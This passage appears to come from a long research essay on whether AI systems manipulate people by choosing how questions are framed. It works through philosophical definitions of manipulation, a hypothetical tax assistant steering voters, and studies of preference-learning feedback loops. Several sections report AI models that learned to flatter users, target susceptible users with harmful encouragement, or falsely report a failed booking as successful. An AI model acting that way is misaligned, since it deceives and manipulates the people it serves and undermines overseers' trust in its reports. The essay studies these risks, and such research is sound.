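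Thinking about fairness can lower support for admitting journalists as well as raise it, so the 73% didn't necessarily give a better-considered answer than the people who hadn't thought about it. When the communist question came first, support for American journalists was 66% instead of 90%, presumably because some people who had just refused one side felt unable to demand access for the other. Admitting both sides and admitting neither are both evenhanded, and the order of the questions influences which one people choose.

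Real reasons can therefore leave the verdict open. Bermúdez's point does show that a person who responds to a frame need not be confused or irrational, so a critic cannot simply accuse the system of exploiting a mistake. But even if the system said nothing false and raised only considerations the person accepts, it still selected which to present first, and it may have done so because it predicted which verdict each would lead to.

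### If nobody's preference was frustrated

Some people would admit communist journalists only if the question about American journalists came first. Suppose an AI system asks one of them the questions in that order to get a yes, and gets it. The person is content with the answer and with the policy that follows. If the questions had come in the other order, they would have said no and been just as content.

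It is hard to say what this person could complain about. If they object that the system deprived them of the "no" they would otherwise have given, they would have an equally good objection to the other order, which would have deprived them of the "yes". If either objection succeeds, anyone who asks them the question wrongs them, whatever order they use.

This challenge doesn't apply to every case. The frame may have hidden a preference the person had, or left them with a false belief, like the patient who misread the wording about survival. There may also be a right answer about the journalists, in which case leading people to the wrong one could harm others, including the journalists whom the policy turns away. But suppose the preference was indeterminate, the wording misled nobody, and there was no right answer. If the system chose the frame to steer people to a particular verdict, but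 nobody was denied anything they wanted, what did it do wrong?

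## Is it manipulation if no settled preference was overridden?

Suppose a government uses an AI assistant to ask voters about Schelling's child tax, and its operators reward it for winning support for a law under which the tax gap between childless people and parents is larger for the rich. The assistant predicts that one voter will support the law if asked about a surcharge on the childless and oppose it if asked about a reduction for parents, so it asks about the surcharge. Like Schelling's students, she says the childless poor should pay a smaller surcharge than the childless rich, and so endorses a law that gives rich parents a bigger tax break than poor ones. But the assistant told her nothing false, her preference about the gap was frame-indeterminate, and she is content with her answer.

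Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation, but they usually distinguish it from coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative, and from rational persuasion, which offers reasons the person can assess. On some accounts, manipulation must involve a mistake or a harm, so applying them requires something to compare the voter's answer with. On others, it depends on how the assistant selected its words, so the assistant may have manipulated her even though she had no preference for it to override.

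### Did the assistant induce a mistake?

In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) explains that a belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and a pattern of attention if it dwells too much on something less relevant. This definition doesn't require the person to have a prior preference. Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous without good cause, whatever Othello wanted beforehand.

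Some frames create false beliefs. Yeo argues in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures* that survival and mortality frames may imply different limits on the true rates. If patients take "80% survive" to mean at least 80%, and "20% die" to mean at least 20%, the two descriptions are not equivalent and at least one may mislead. But a voter who sees the exact tax bills has no such false belief.

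The framing more plausibly causes a fault in her attention. The word "surcharge" draws it to the burden on the childless poor and away from the bigger tax break for rich parents. If both are relevant, she has paid too little attention to one of them, whichever law is right. Noggle's account can therefore apply even if no verdict is correct, as long as there is some standard for which considerations deserve attention. The word "reduction" causes the opposite neglect. An interviewer who happened to use either word would not be manipulating anyone, though, because the definition covers only attempts to make someone fall short of a standard.

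Defenders of this approach disagree about whose standard counts. Noggle (1996) used the influencer's own, so the assistant would manipulate the voter only if it regarded her narrowed attention as faulty. It is hard to say what that would mean for an AI system. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that people generally think AI systems lack intentions, so a definition that requires an intention to trick someone fits poorly when no person had one. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which avoids this problem but requires someone to say how much attention each burden deserves. Anne Barnhill adds that the lapse must typically be against the person's own interests. If the voter is a rich parent, the law benefits her, so it is hard to call this manipulation.

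Noggle's more recent account, from 2025, treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's better judgment. The voter had no settled judgment about the gap, so she did not act against her better judgment. Her most likely mistake is about herself, since she may assume she would have given the same answer however the assistant put the question. The assistant can rely on that belief without having created it. If it reports her answer to the government as her settled view, the government will make the same mistake.

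### Did it bypass her reasoning?

Manipulation is often said to bypass reason. Subliminal messages would literally do this, if they worked as people imagine, because they would change behaviour without any deliberation. The voter, however, deliberated about what poor and rich households can afford and reached a sensible conclusion about surcharges.

A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation. The word "surcharge" is no reason to favour a larger gap, so the assistant's choice of it would qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that dressing up for a job interview would also qualify, but few people would call that manipulation.

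Several philosophers therefore explain manipulation as damage to a person's reasoning. On Massimo Renzo's account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. If the reasons favour neither tax law, the voter cannot have chosen the wrong one. Her concern for the poor was also a good reason, even though she applied it to only some of the relevant facts.

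Moti Gorin's account is easier to apply. He describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and he allows that the target may reason perfectly well. The assistant would have said "reduction" if that word had won support for the law, so the law's merits played no part in its choice of word, whether or not there is a correct answer about the tax.

Researchers who test AI systems have adopted similar definitions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. It builds on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which separates harm in the process of influence from harm in its outcome and holds that a lack of transparency always circumvents a person's rational decision-making. The assistant hid its goal, so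 it probably fails this test.

The 2026 evaluation also says that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. This test is less helpful here because the voter would give one answer under the surcharge frame and the opposite answer under the reduction frame. If withstanding scrutiny means that an answer must hold under both frames, nobody could rationally persuade her of either one.

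### Was the influence hidden?

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. They name framing as one method. They think a cafeteria plausibly manipulates its customers by placing healthy food at eye level, although this may be justified. They don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, because it works openly and helps people think.

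The tax assistant resembles the cafeteria. The voter can see the word "surcharge", but not that the assistant chose it for its effect on her. Susser and his colleagues say the harm is the loss of self-authorship, their term for deciding for oneself how and why to act. Someone can lose this without having had a preference, because a voter with no view about the gap still has an interest in forming one herself.

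But manipulation may not have to be hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk describes a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how and why companies target her, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. The tax assistant could likewise announce that it says "surcharge" because the word wins support. The word might still sway a voter, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that framing effects were no smaller when they told people to consider other ways of describing a case. If manipulation must be hidden, the announcement would clear the assistant of manipulation even if the voter gave the same answer for the same reasons. A defender of that requirement could reply that the voter can now refuse or ask for the other description, which is a real improvement.

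Klenk also objects that whether an act counts as manipulation would depend too much on its target. Suppose the assistant asks two voters the same question for the same purpose, and only one of them has read Schelling. It would be odd if the assistant had behaved manipulatively towards one and not the other. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum partly answer this objection, because they treat the attempt to hide an influence as central and say only that the manipulator has not succeeded if the target notices.

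### Was the assistant indifferent to reasons?

On Klenk's definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be to do so. Klenk originally called this disregard "carelessness". In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he prefers "indifference" because "carelessness" made people picture someone lazy rather than a schemer with a careful plan.

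The assistant meets both conditions. It used "surcharge" to get the voter's support, and it would have done so even if the word had revealed nothing about the tax. The word revealed a real reason, the burden on the childless poor, but only as a side effect. The definition does not require a false belief, hidden influence or a prior preference, and it applies even if there turn out to be no reasons for either law.

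It also suits AI systems fairly well, although "aims" and "disregards" sound like descriptions of a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out versions of an app and keeps whichever gets more people to vote for a certain candidate. That process doesn't depend on whether users learn any reason to vote for the candidate, so we can call it indifferent without deciding whether the algorithm has intentions. The encyclopedia also mentions that the manipulation might be traced back to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

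However, the definition may not count a cleverer assistant as manipulative. Klenk's second condition concerns reasons *for* what the manipulator wants. Suppose an assistant searches for the frame that best reveals the reasons for a larger gap and settles on "surcharge". It isn't indifferent to revealing reasons, but it would have searched just as hard for the opposite reasons if its operators had wanted the opposite answer. When a verdict is frame-indeterminate, there are often real reasons on both sides, so such an assistant will usually find some. A lawyer in court also looks for reasons that favor the client, but the jury knows whom the lawyer works for and hears from the other side, while the voter thinks she is answering a neutral question. So even if hiddenness doesn't define manipulation, it helps explain what is wrong with this case.

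Klenk does not present his definition as a moral judgment. It covers parents who get young children to behave without giving reasons the children could understand, and he suspects this is often permissible. So showing that the assistant was indifferent to reasons does not settle whether it did anything wrong.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four axes on which definitions of manipulation differ, without choosing a single definition, and discusses how researchers could measure each axis.

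| Axis | What it covers | The tax assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Whether influencing people raises the reward a system receives in training | Present, because support for the law earns reward |
| Intent | Whether the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour affects an objective | Present if it would change the frame to get the same answer |
| Covertness | How far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them | Present unless it discloses what it is doing |
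| Harm | Whether the person would have been better off without the influence | No obvious harm to the voter |

Researchers can find incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. Here, the assistant's wording affects the voter's answer, which affects the reward, so the assistant can raise its reward by changing her answer. An incentive alone doesn't make a system manipulative, because the system may never learn to act on it. Researchers can look for intent by changing the effects of the system's actions and seeing whether it adapts.

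Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, but they note that it is hard to measure. People may misunderstand how a system works, and asking whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

Harm is the only axis that requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. The voter might otherwise have been given the reduction frame, some other question, or no question at all, and each comparison gives a different result. The assistant probably did not manipulate the voter if manipulation requires harm, but it did if the other three axes are enough.

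If manipulation doesn't require harm, though, the definition can cover too much. Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation, which Carroll and colleagues consider too broad. For example, a tutoring program that arranges maths exercises to help students learn is supposed to influence them. The tax assistant differs because the voter never asked it to change her mind and didn't know it was trying to.

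### What the voter could object to

As in the journalist survey, the voter can't complain merely because she would have answered differently in the other frame. But she can object to how the assistant chose the frame, and that objection doesn't apply to everyone who asks her a question.

Some defenders of steering people's choices argue that every question needs some frame, so choosing one deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway to a job interview. He is bound to bump into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The example shows that an influence can be wrong even if some influence of that kind was unavoidable. It doesn't show what was wrong in the voter's case, because the rival misses an interview, while the voter loses nothing she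 wanted.

Renzo thinks manipulation is wrong even when it causes no loss, because the manipulator uses people's own capacity to reason as a means to the manipulator's ends. The assistant used the voter's concern for the poor to win support for a law with bigger tax breaks for the rich, and this remains true however content she is. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is not wrong in itself, but only when it infringes some other right. Her view would require critics to name that right. They might say that voters, or everyone who will live under the law, have a right to an honest consultation. Either right would also protect the public, to whom the assistant has given a false impression of what voters think.

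### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

One arguably fair test is whether the voter herself thinks the influence was good for her. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed a test of this kind for nudges, which steer people towards an option without forbidding the others or significantly changing their incentives. They say in *Nudge* (2008) that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

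Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes three categories of cases. In the first, people already have a clear preference and the nudge helps them act on it, as when a doctor texts a forgetful heart patient to take his medication. In the second, people know they lack self-control and welcome help, like a smoker who quits because of graphic warnings on the packet. The "as judged by themselves" standard is fairly easy to apply in both. It is harder to apply in the third, where people would be content with more than one result, or where the nudge itself creates the preference.

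Thomas, one of Sunstein's examples, is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. He agrees if his doctor recommends it and emphasises how much he could lose without it, but declines if the doctor advises against it and emphasises how much he could lose by having it. Thomas would think he was better off either way, so the doctor cannot use Thomas's own judgment to decide what to say. Sunstein concludes that "there is no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", meaning someone must ask directly what would be good for Thomas. He also suggests looking at what informed people usually choose when making an active choice.

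He still thinks the standard rules out some nudges. In another of his examples, Gretchen starts eating salad after her employer makes it the most visible food in the cafeteria. If she disliked the salad, the nudge would fail the standard.

The economist Robert Sugden replied in 2018 that Sunstein was wrong to treat Thomas's satisfaction as settled. If Thomas agrees to the operation and then, just before surgery, reads a medical website that emphasises the risks, he may wish he had declined. On Sugden's account, Thomas's preferences depended on context all along, so the doctor only chose the context in which Thomas decided and did not replace one preference with another.

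This makes the standard circular. Let *f* be a frame that emphasises the benefits and *g* one that emphasises the risks. In *f*, Thomas thinks the operation makes him better off, so he approves of the doctor's use of *f*. In *g*, he thinks the opposite and approves of the use of *g*. The doctor can't use Thomas's judgment to choose between the frames until somebody decides which frame Thomas should judge from. Sugden argues that Sunstein therefore still needs latent preferences, and that psychology gives us no grounds to believe in them.

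Sugden seems right about Thomas, but his general rejection of latent preferences is more doubtful, because people repeat many of their moral judgments consistently. The tax voter, however, has no latent preference by assumption. The standard protects her even less than it protects Gretchen, since she would accept either law and the standard therefore rules out neither. Her contentment is also weaker evidence than it first appeared, because it may last only while she thinks about surcharges, and an assistant could preserve it by keeping the other description from her.

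The same difficulty affects the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that people "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. The voter could sincerely endorse either answer under the framing that produced it.

### Hausman's rules of thumb

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, accepts that there is often no hidden preference to consult, but thinks we can still judge people's choices by using generalisations about what is good for people. For example, fruit is a healthier dessert than chocolate mousse, it is good to be healthier, and mousse has no other generally important benefit. He thinks these claims justify a cafeteria in displaying the fruit more prominently, even if a particular customer would have been just as happy with the mousse. The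 manager cannot know what is best for each customer, but the risk is low because anyone who wants the mousse can still take it.

This would help with Thomas. His doctor could ask whether patients like him generally live longer or better after the operation, and frame the choice accordingly. Thomas may have no determinate preference even though there is a fact about what would be good for him, so Hausman's standard can apply where Sunstein's fails. But the facts may not favor either choice, and Hausman admits he leaves open how much evidence a policymaker needs.

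The standard is much less useful for the tax, because the voter is judging what other people should pay and not what is good for her. The obvious moral equivalent, a rule of thumb such as "favour the poor", doesn't help her choose between her conflicting answers, because it produces both of them. She followed it when she said the childless poor should pay a smaller surcharge, and she would have followed it again by refusing rich parents a bigger reduction.

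Hausman also assumes that the nudger has the authority to promote benefits that almost nobody disputes. But people disagree about how much help different families should get, and a government that asks voters for their opinions has not authorised an assistant to change them. The voter is also less free than the customer who can see the mousse, unless she knows that the tax can be described another way.

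### Explanation and manipulation

A rule against lying would not have stopped the assistant. Armstrong argues more generally that truthfulness cannot distinguish manipulation from explanation. A good explainer simplifies, leaves out details (some of them arguably relevant), emphasises what helps the listener understand, and plays down what would confuse them. A skilled manipulator does all these things too. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps another person off a plane by telling them about real crashes. Armstrong adds that a manipulator could even tell the whole truth and influence the listener through the order of the facts.

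Armstrong thinks the only difference left is whether the listener ends up with a better understanding. But understanding is hard to measure, and a system rewarded for improving it would be trying to produce particular mental states, which is close to what designers wanted to prevent. He concludes that there is no sharp boundary, but still thinks designers can ban extreme practices and reduce the incentive to manipulate by giving AI systems values close to ours.

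His argument works well against any rule that lists forbidden ways of speaking. It also challenges the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their "full awareness or understanding". Hardly anyone fully understands what an expert tells them, so a doctor who simplifies an explanation so that a patient will take a necessary drug might count as a manipulator.

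The argument that no settled preference was overridden is less effective against Gorin and Klenk, whose accounts concern why someone chose the words. Suppose one assistant says "surcharge" because voters find it the clearest word, while another says it because it wins support. Both ask the same question, but if a clearer word lost support, only the first assistant would switch to it.

Part of Armstrong's objection still holds, because whether a method reveals reasons depends on what the listener understands afterwards. In the tax case, however, we can check some of that understanding without taking sides. The voter understands the law if she can work out what rich and poor families would pay with and without a child, and can see that the reduction and the surcharge describe the same gap. If the assistant leaves her unable to do this, it has not explained the law, whichever answer she gives.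 If she understands this and is still drawn to both answers, no further fact about the law can settle which burden the assistant should emphasise. Armstrong then seems right that designers have to rely on their own values.

Accounts that depend on why the assistant chose its words are also hard to enforce. The voter sees only one question, and it looks the same whether the assistant wanted to explain the law or to win her support. To tell which, someone with access to the assistant would have to change which answer earns the reward and see whether the wording changes too.

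## How could a system that learns preferences steer them?

The tax assistant's operators wanted a particular law to win. But a system that learns from people's reactions to its own wording can come to choose its words for their effect even when its developers favour no outcome.

### The feedback loop

The loop starts when the system describes options or asks a question in a frame that affects people's answers. Developers treat those answers as a measure of what people want or how well the system did, and training makes the system more likely to repeat whatever scored well, including the frame. More people then see that frame, and their answers become the next round of training data.

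Suppose a city trains an assistant to describe draft laws to residents, who respond with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. One draft is a child tax under which the gap between childless people and parents is larger for the rich. At first, the assistant describes it half the time as a surcharge on the childless and half the time as a reduction for parents. Here are some invented approval rates:

| Frame | Bills stated correctly | Thumbs up | Use before training | Use after training |
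|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surcharge | Yes | 70% | 50% | 88% |
| Reduction | Yes | 50% | 50% | 12% |

The last column comes from a standard idealised formula that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses to explain why models learn to agree with users too readily. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* is how hard the developers push for high scores. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the score is the approval rate and *β* is 10, the ratio of the surcharge frame's probability to the reduction frame's rises by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4. Doubling *β* would raise the surcharge frame's share to 98%.

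An accuracy check can weed out false descriptions, but it doesn't affect the choice between two true ones. If the city awarded extra points for accuracy, both descriptions would earn them, and the shared bonus would cancel out in the rescaling.

Nor does anyone have to intend manipulation, since training would have favoured "reduction" just as readily if that word had earned the 70%.

The ratings also don't show what the residents approved of, since some may have liked the law and others the writing. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, point out that comparisons show which answer people prefer but not why, and that the answers being compared come from the model itself. They built a model whose better answers also tended to carry an irrelevant trait, such as praise for a brand. Raters chose the better answers, and optimising for those choices spread the trait too.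 The trait did not spread when the researchers removed its link with quality. A frame could therefore become more common without changing anybody's verdict, just because the clearest descriptions happened to use it.

The loop can only amplify a frame that the system already uses. In the formula, a frame that starts at 1% rises to 7% after one round of training. But if the city repeated the training, starting each time from the latest version, the frame would reach about 80% after three rounds.

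Ratings can also push a system towards the truth. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which a user had expressed a mistaken view, and scored possible replies with publicly available reward models, which predict people's ratings. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average than replies that corrected it. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made endorsement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Because the questions had right answers, the researchers could tell when the scores were misleading. In the tax example, they could find that "surcharge" scores higher, but they would have no grounds for calling that an error.

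Real training data contain answers that vary in this way. Ghafouri and colleagues found 281 cases in which one person had rated the harmfulness of two requests that the researchers judged equivalent. In 16.7% of these cases, the two scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. The cases came from only three pairs of requests, so the percentage may differ in other data.

### When the system can change its judge

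Researchers often describe a learning system as a *Markov decision process*, which has states *s*, actions *a*, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that scores each step from *s* to *s′*. The reward function stays the same, as if the person judging the system never changed.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that preferences stay fixed in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* includes the person's cognitive state *θ*, which covers anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each *θ* has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>, and an action can change *θ* as well as the outside world. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* when no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under the reward functions of every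 *θ* the person could reach.

In the main example, Bob has an AI system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores being shown more at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state. The situation is normatively ambiguous because the natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, while the influenced Bob wants it always to show him them.

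The system's best policy therefore depends on which Bob does the scoring. If doing nothing scores 0, the totals over three steps are:

| Objective | Who scores each step | Always influence | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 3 × 100 = 300 | 0 |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | 3 × −100 = −300 | 0 |

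Under the real-time objective, influencing Bob loses reward at the first step and gains it back at later ones. The gains equal the loss after two steps and exceed it from the third onwards. Under the final objective, influence produces a net gain from the first step, because the natural Bob's objection never counts.

The initial objective protects Bob here, but only because he started in his natural state. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him in it, however miserable he became.

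The numbers don't determine which Bob should have the final say. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. For example, Bob could be a child who dreads piano lessons at first and later loves them.

They liken ordinary training from human feedback to the final objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it has already affected them. They also list it with "myopic" objectives, which count only the current step, and this fits with rating one answer at a time. Recommender systems that maximise clicks are closer to the real-time objective. The initial objective best describes a system whose developers learn someone's preferences once and then optimise for them over long conversations. All of these matches are approximate.

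### Treating the frame as the changeable state

We can apply the model to Schelling's tax by letting *θ* be the frame. Suppose a voter scores two laws out of ten:

| | Gap larger for the rich | Same gap for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Surcharge frame | 7 | 3 |
| Reduction frame | 4 | 6 |

Neither law is best in both frames, so this case is normatively ambiguous too. A system that maximises the final score would say "surcharge" and propose the larger gap, because that scores 7 and the best it can get by saying "reduction" is 6. But the extra point doesn't show that she prefers the larger gap. She has only compared the laws within a frame, and she may give higher scores when she thinks about surcharges.

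The voter's case differs from Bob's in several ways. Bob had a view before the system did anything. If the voter had none until the system asked, the initial objective has no evaluation to use, and whoever asks first supplies one. The system also loses 100 points at first by influencing Bob, whereas it may lose none by framing a question as it asks it. A developer could discourage the system from influencing Bob by having it look only one step ahead, but a frame can raise the reward within that step. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about clickbait, which a short-sighted system tends to choose because the bad effects come later.

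The model also gives each state a full set of evaluations, so it describes a person whose preferences really change. If the voter has a latent preference, it stays the same and only her report of it changes. Even if she has none, she may not stay in one frame. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents saw both versions of the disease problem and still felt the pull of each. The model could represent this as a third state, but someone would have to find out how people in that state score the two laws.

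### Rigging

A system can also steer by choosing where its goal comes from. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn their reward function while acting on it. In one example, a child will aim to become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. Success is worth 10 points to a would-be banker and 1 point to a would-be doctor. The child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", so it asks its mother. It learns nothing from her answer, because it chose its goal when it chose whom to ask.

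Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* when the system's actions can change which goal it should expect to end up with. Such a system may even accept a loss under every possible goal. If asking the mother cost one point whichever career turned out to be right, the child would still ask her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

Their safeguard is a learning target that the system's actions cannot affect, which makes the process *uninfluenceable*. In symbols, this requires

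*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> *P*(*R* | *μ*) × *P*(*μ* | *h*),

where *h* is the history of what the system has done and seen, and each *μ* is a way the world might be. By acting, the system can find out more about which world it is in, but the link from each world to a goal, *P*(*R* | *μ*), is fixed in advance. If the parents always agree, for example, asking either one just reveals what they both think.

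Not knowing how people will answer gives weaker protection. Suppose the child thinks each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other. The child then cannot expect a better goal from one parent than from the other, so the process is *unriggable*. But if the parents happen to disagree, the child's arbitrary choice of parent still decides its career. A system that knew nothing about framing would be in the same position with the voter.

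The two frames can take the place of the parents in this example. Suppose that in some world the voter would support the larger gap if asked about a surcharge and oppose it if asked about a reduction, and that the system adopts whichever answer it gets. After asking about a surcharge, the system is certain that its goal is the larger gap, so *P*(*R* | *μ*) for that goal must be 1 in this world. After asking about a reduction, it is certain of the opposite, so the same probability must be 0. No fixed link satisfies both, so the system's choice of frame affects its goal.

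If the voter had a latent preference, it would be a fact about the world, and the designers could link the system's goal to it. Her answers would then be evidence about that preference, although some would be misleading. If her preference is frame-indeterminate, there is no such fact. The designers could instead link the goal to a correct moral answer about the tax, since no wording could change it, but the system would not learn from it what she prefers.

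Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by stipulating a default policy. The system's goal is then whatever it would have learned by following that policy, regardless of what it actually does. In their simulation, the default is to go to the mother, so the correct career is by definition the one she names. Designers could likewise define the voter's preference as the answer she would give in the reduction frame. The system would then gain nothing by saying "surcharge", but only because the designers had already chosen the frame.

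A system that averages scores across frames still has to choose how much weight to give each frame. With equal weights, the voter's scores above average 5.5 for the larger gap and 4.5 for the equal one. If the reduction frame counts three times as much as the surcharge frame, the averages are 4.75 and 5.25, so the equal gap scores higher.

A stipulated frame is still an improvement, because it moves the choice from the system to someone who can be asked to defend it. But the designers would have to settle the frame early. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable.

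### What training studies have found

Researchers have tested several parts of the loop, but not the whole loop with real people and equivalent frames. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether the wording of a question can affect the reward function a system learns. They taught people the scoring rules of a simple driving game and had them compare pairs of routes. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

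The question about immediate outcomes shifted people's choices slightly towards the routes that collected more points. The question about decision-making had no statistically significant effect. An algorithm then estimated the scoring rules from people's choices, assuming they had judged the routes the way their question suggested. It reached near-perfect play more often with data from either reworded question than with data from the plain one.

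Each group had only nine people, and the three questions ask about different things, so they are not equivalent frames. The researchers had also taught everyone the scoring rules, so they could check which wording helped the algorithm recover those rules. Nobody could run that check on a frame-indeterminate verdict, because it has no right answer to check against. A different wording might make voters' answers more consistent and easier to learn from without making them more accurate.

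Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on approval can teach a model to single out susceptible people. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed their problems with the model as they would with a therapist. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Even when these few made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving the others appropriate advice.

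The model had been through safety training, and the researchers never instructed it to target anyone. Its responses varied at random, and training reinforced the ones that earned approval. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed little or no change. In another setting, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking at all.

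Williams and colleagues used simulated users and decided in advance what the susceptible ones would reward. Encouraging drug use is also much cruder than choosing between two accurate descriptions. Still, the study shows that a system can learn to treat people differently according to what each person rewards. It would need this ability in order to shift individual verdicts without changing the total, as in the earlier example of the ten-person committee.

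In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort the user's value judgments, for example because the user left a moral judgment to the assistant. These users typically asked for a verdict ("am I wrong") and rarely pushed back on it. Severe cases were rare. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average.

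The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it did not reliably discourage answers of this kind. So a system trained on approval could be rewarded for supplying people's moral verdicts. The study doesn't show that this changed anyone's values, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply want to defer. They define a judgment as distorted if it isn't authentic to the person's values, but this definition is hard to apply when those values don't settle the verdict.

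### Learning values and weaknesses together

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that even a system that learned only what people value, instead of being trained on approval, would learn how to exploit them. People's behaviour results from their values combined with their irrationalities, and different combinations can produce the same behaviour, so an observer has to add assumptions to separate the two. But a system that already knows someone's values can gradually work out their irrationalities by watching how they behave.

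They illustrate this with a simulated recommender system that earns a point whenever a user watches a whole video. Each video matches the user's preferences to some degree, and also their weaknesses, such as susceptibility to cliffhangers. A good match on either makes the user more likely to finish, but only a match with their preferences benefits them. A benefit score of zero means the user would have been just as well off doing something else.

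A system given both users' preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish 77% of its videos and left them worse off by about 2.4 points a day. A system that always picked the video the user would value most got them to finish only 46%, but left them about 3 points better off. A system initially given only the preferences did less harm at first. As it learned the weaknesses from what users watched, its choices became worse for them and approached those of the first system.

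The numbers are invented, but the result follows from what the system is rewarded for. A system that maximises finished videos can use any weakness that helps to predict whether someone will finish one. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that systems should learn values directly rather than deducing them from behaviour and biases. They consider knowledge of irrationalities more dangerous than knowledge of values, because a system that knows only what people value has to offer them something they value.

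That advice is hard to follow when a verdict is frame-indeterminate, because it assumes that the person's values can be separated from their susceptibility to the frame. The voter's answers can't be separated that way, but a system can still steer her if it can predict what she will say in each frame.

This means personalisation has both benefits and drawbacks. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues for systems that learn what each individual wants, so that minority views aren't lost in an average.

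The same 2026 paper warns that such a system would also learn which framings are most likely to overcome a person's resistance. Over a long relationship, it could gradually shift the person's preferences towards commercially or politically useful ones. The paper calls this process "preference laundering".

Answers shaped by framing could also become real preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe a loop in which preferences shape behaviour and behaviour creates new preferences. They also note that people seem to want their ethics to be consistent. A voter who has publicly supported the larger gap might therefore go on supporting it in either frame. If developers then tested the system, they would find that it had predicted her view correctly, but they could not tell from her answers alone that it had helped create that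 view.

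## What have experiments shown about AI changing moral judgments?

Short conversations with a chatbot can change people's moral judgments, and some of the changes last at least two weeks. But in most of the experiments, the chatbot argued for a position or supplied new information, so the results are weaker evidence about the effect of changing only the wording.

### Conversations about moral questions

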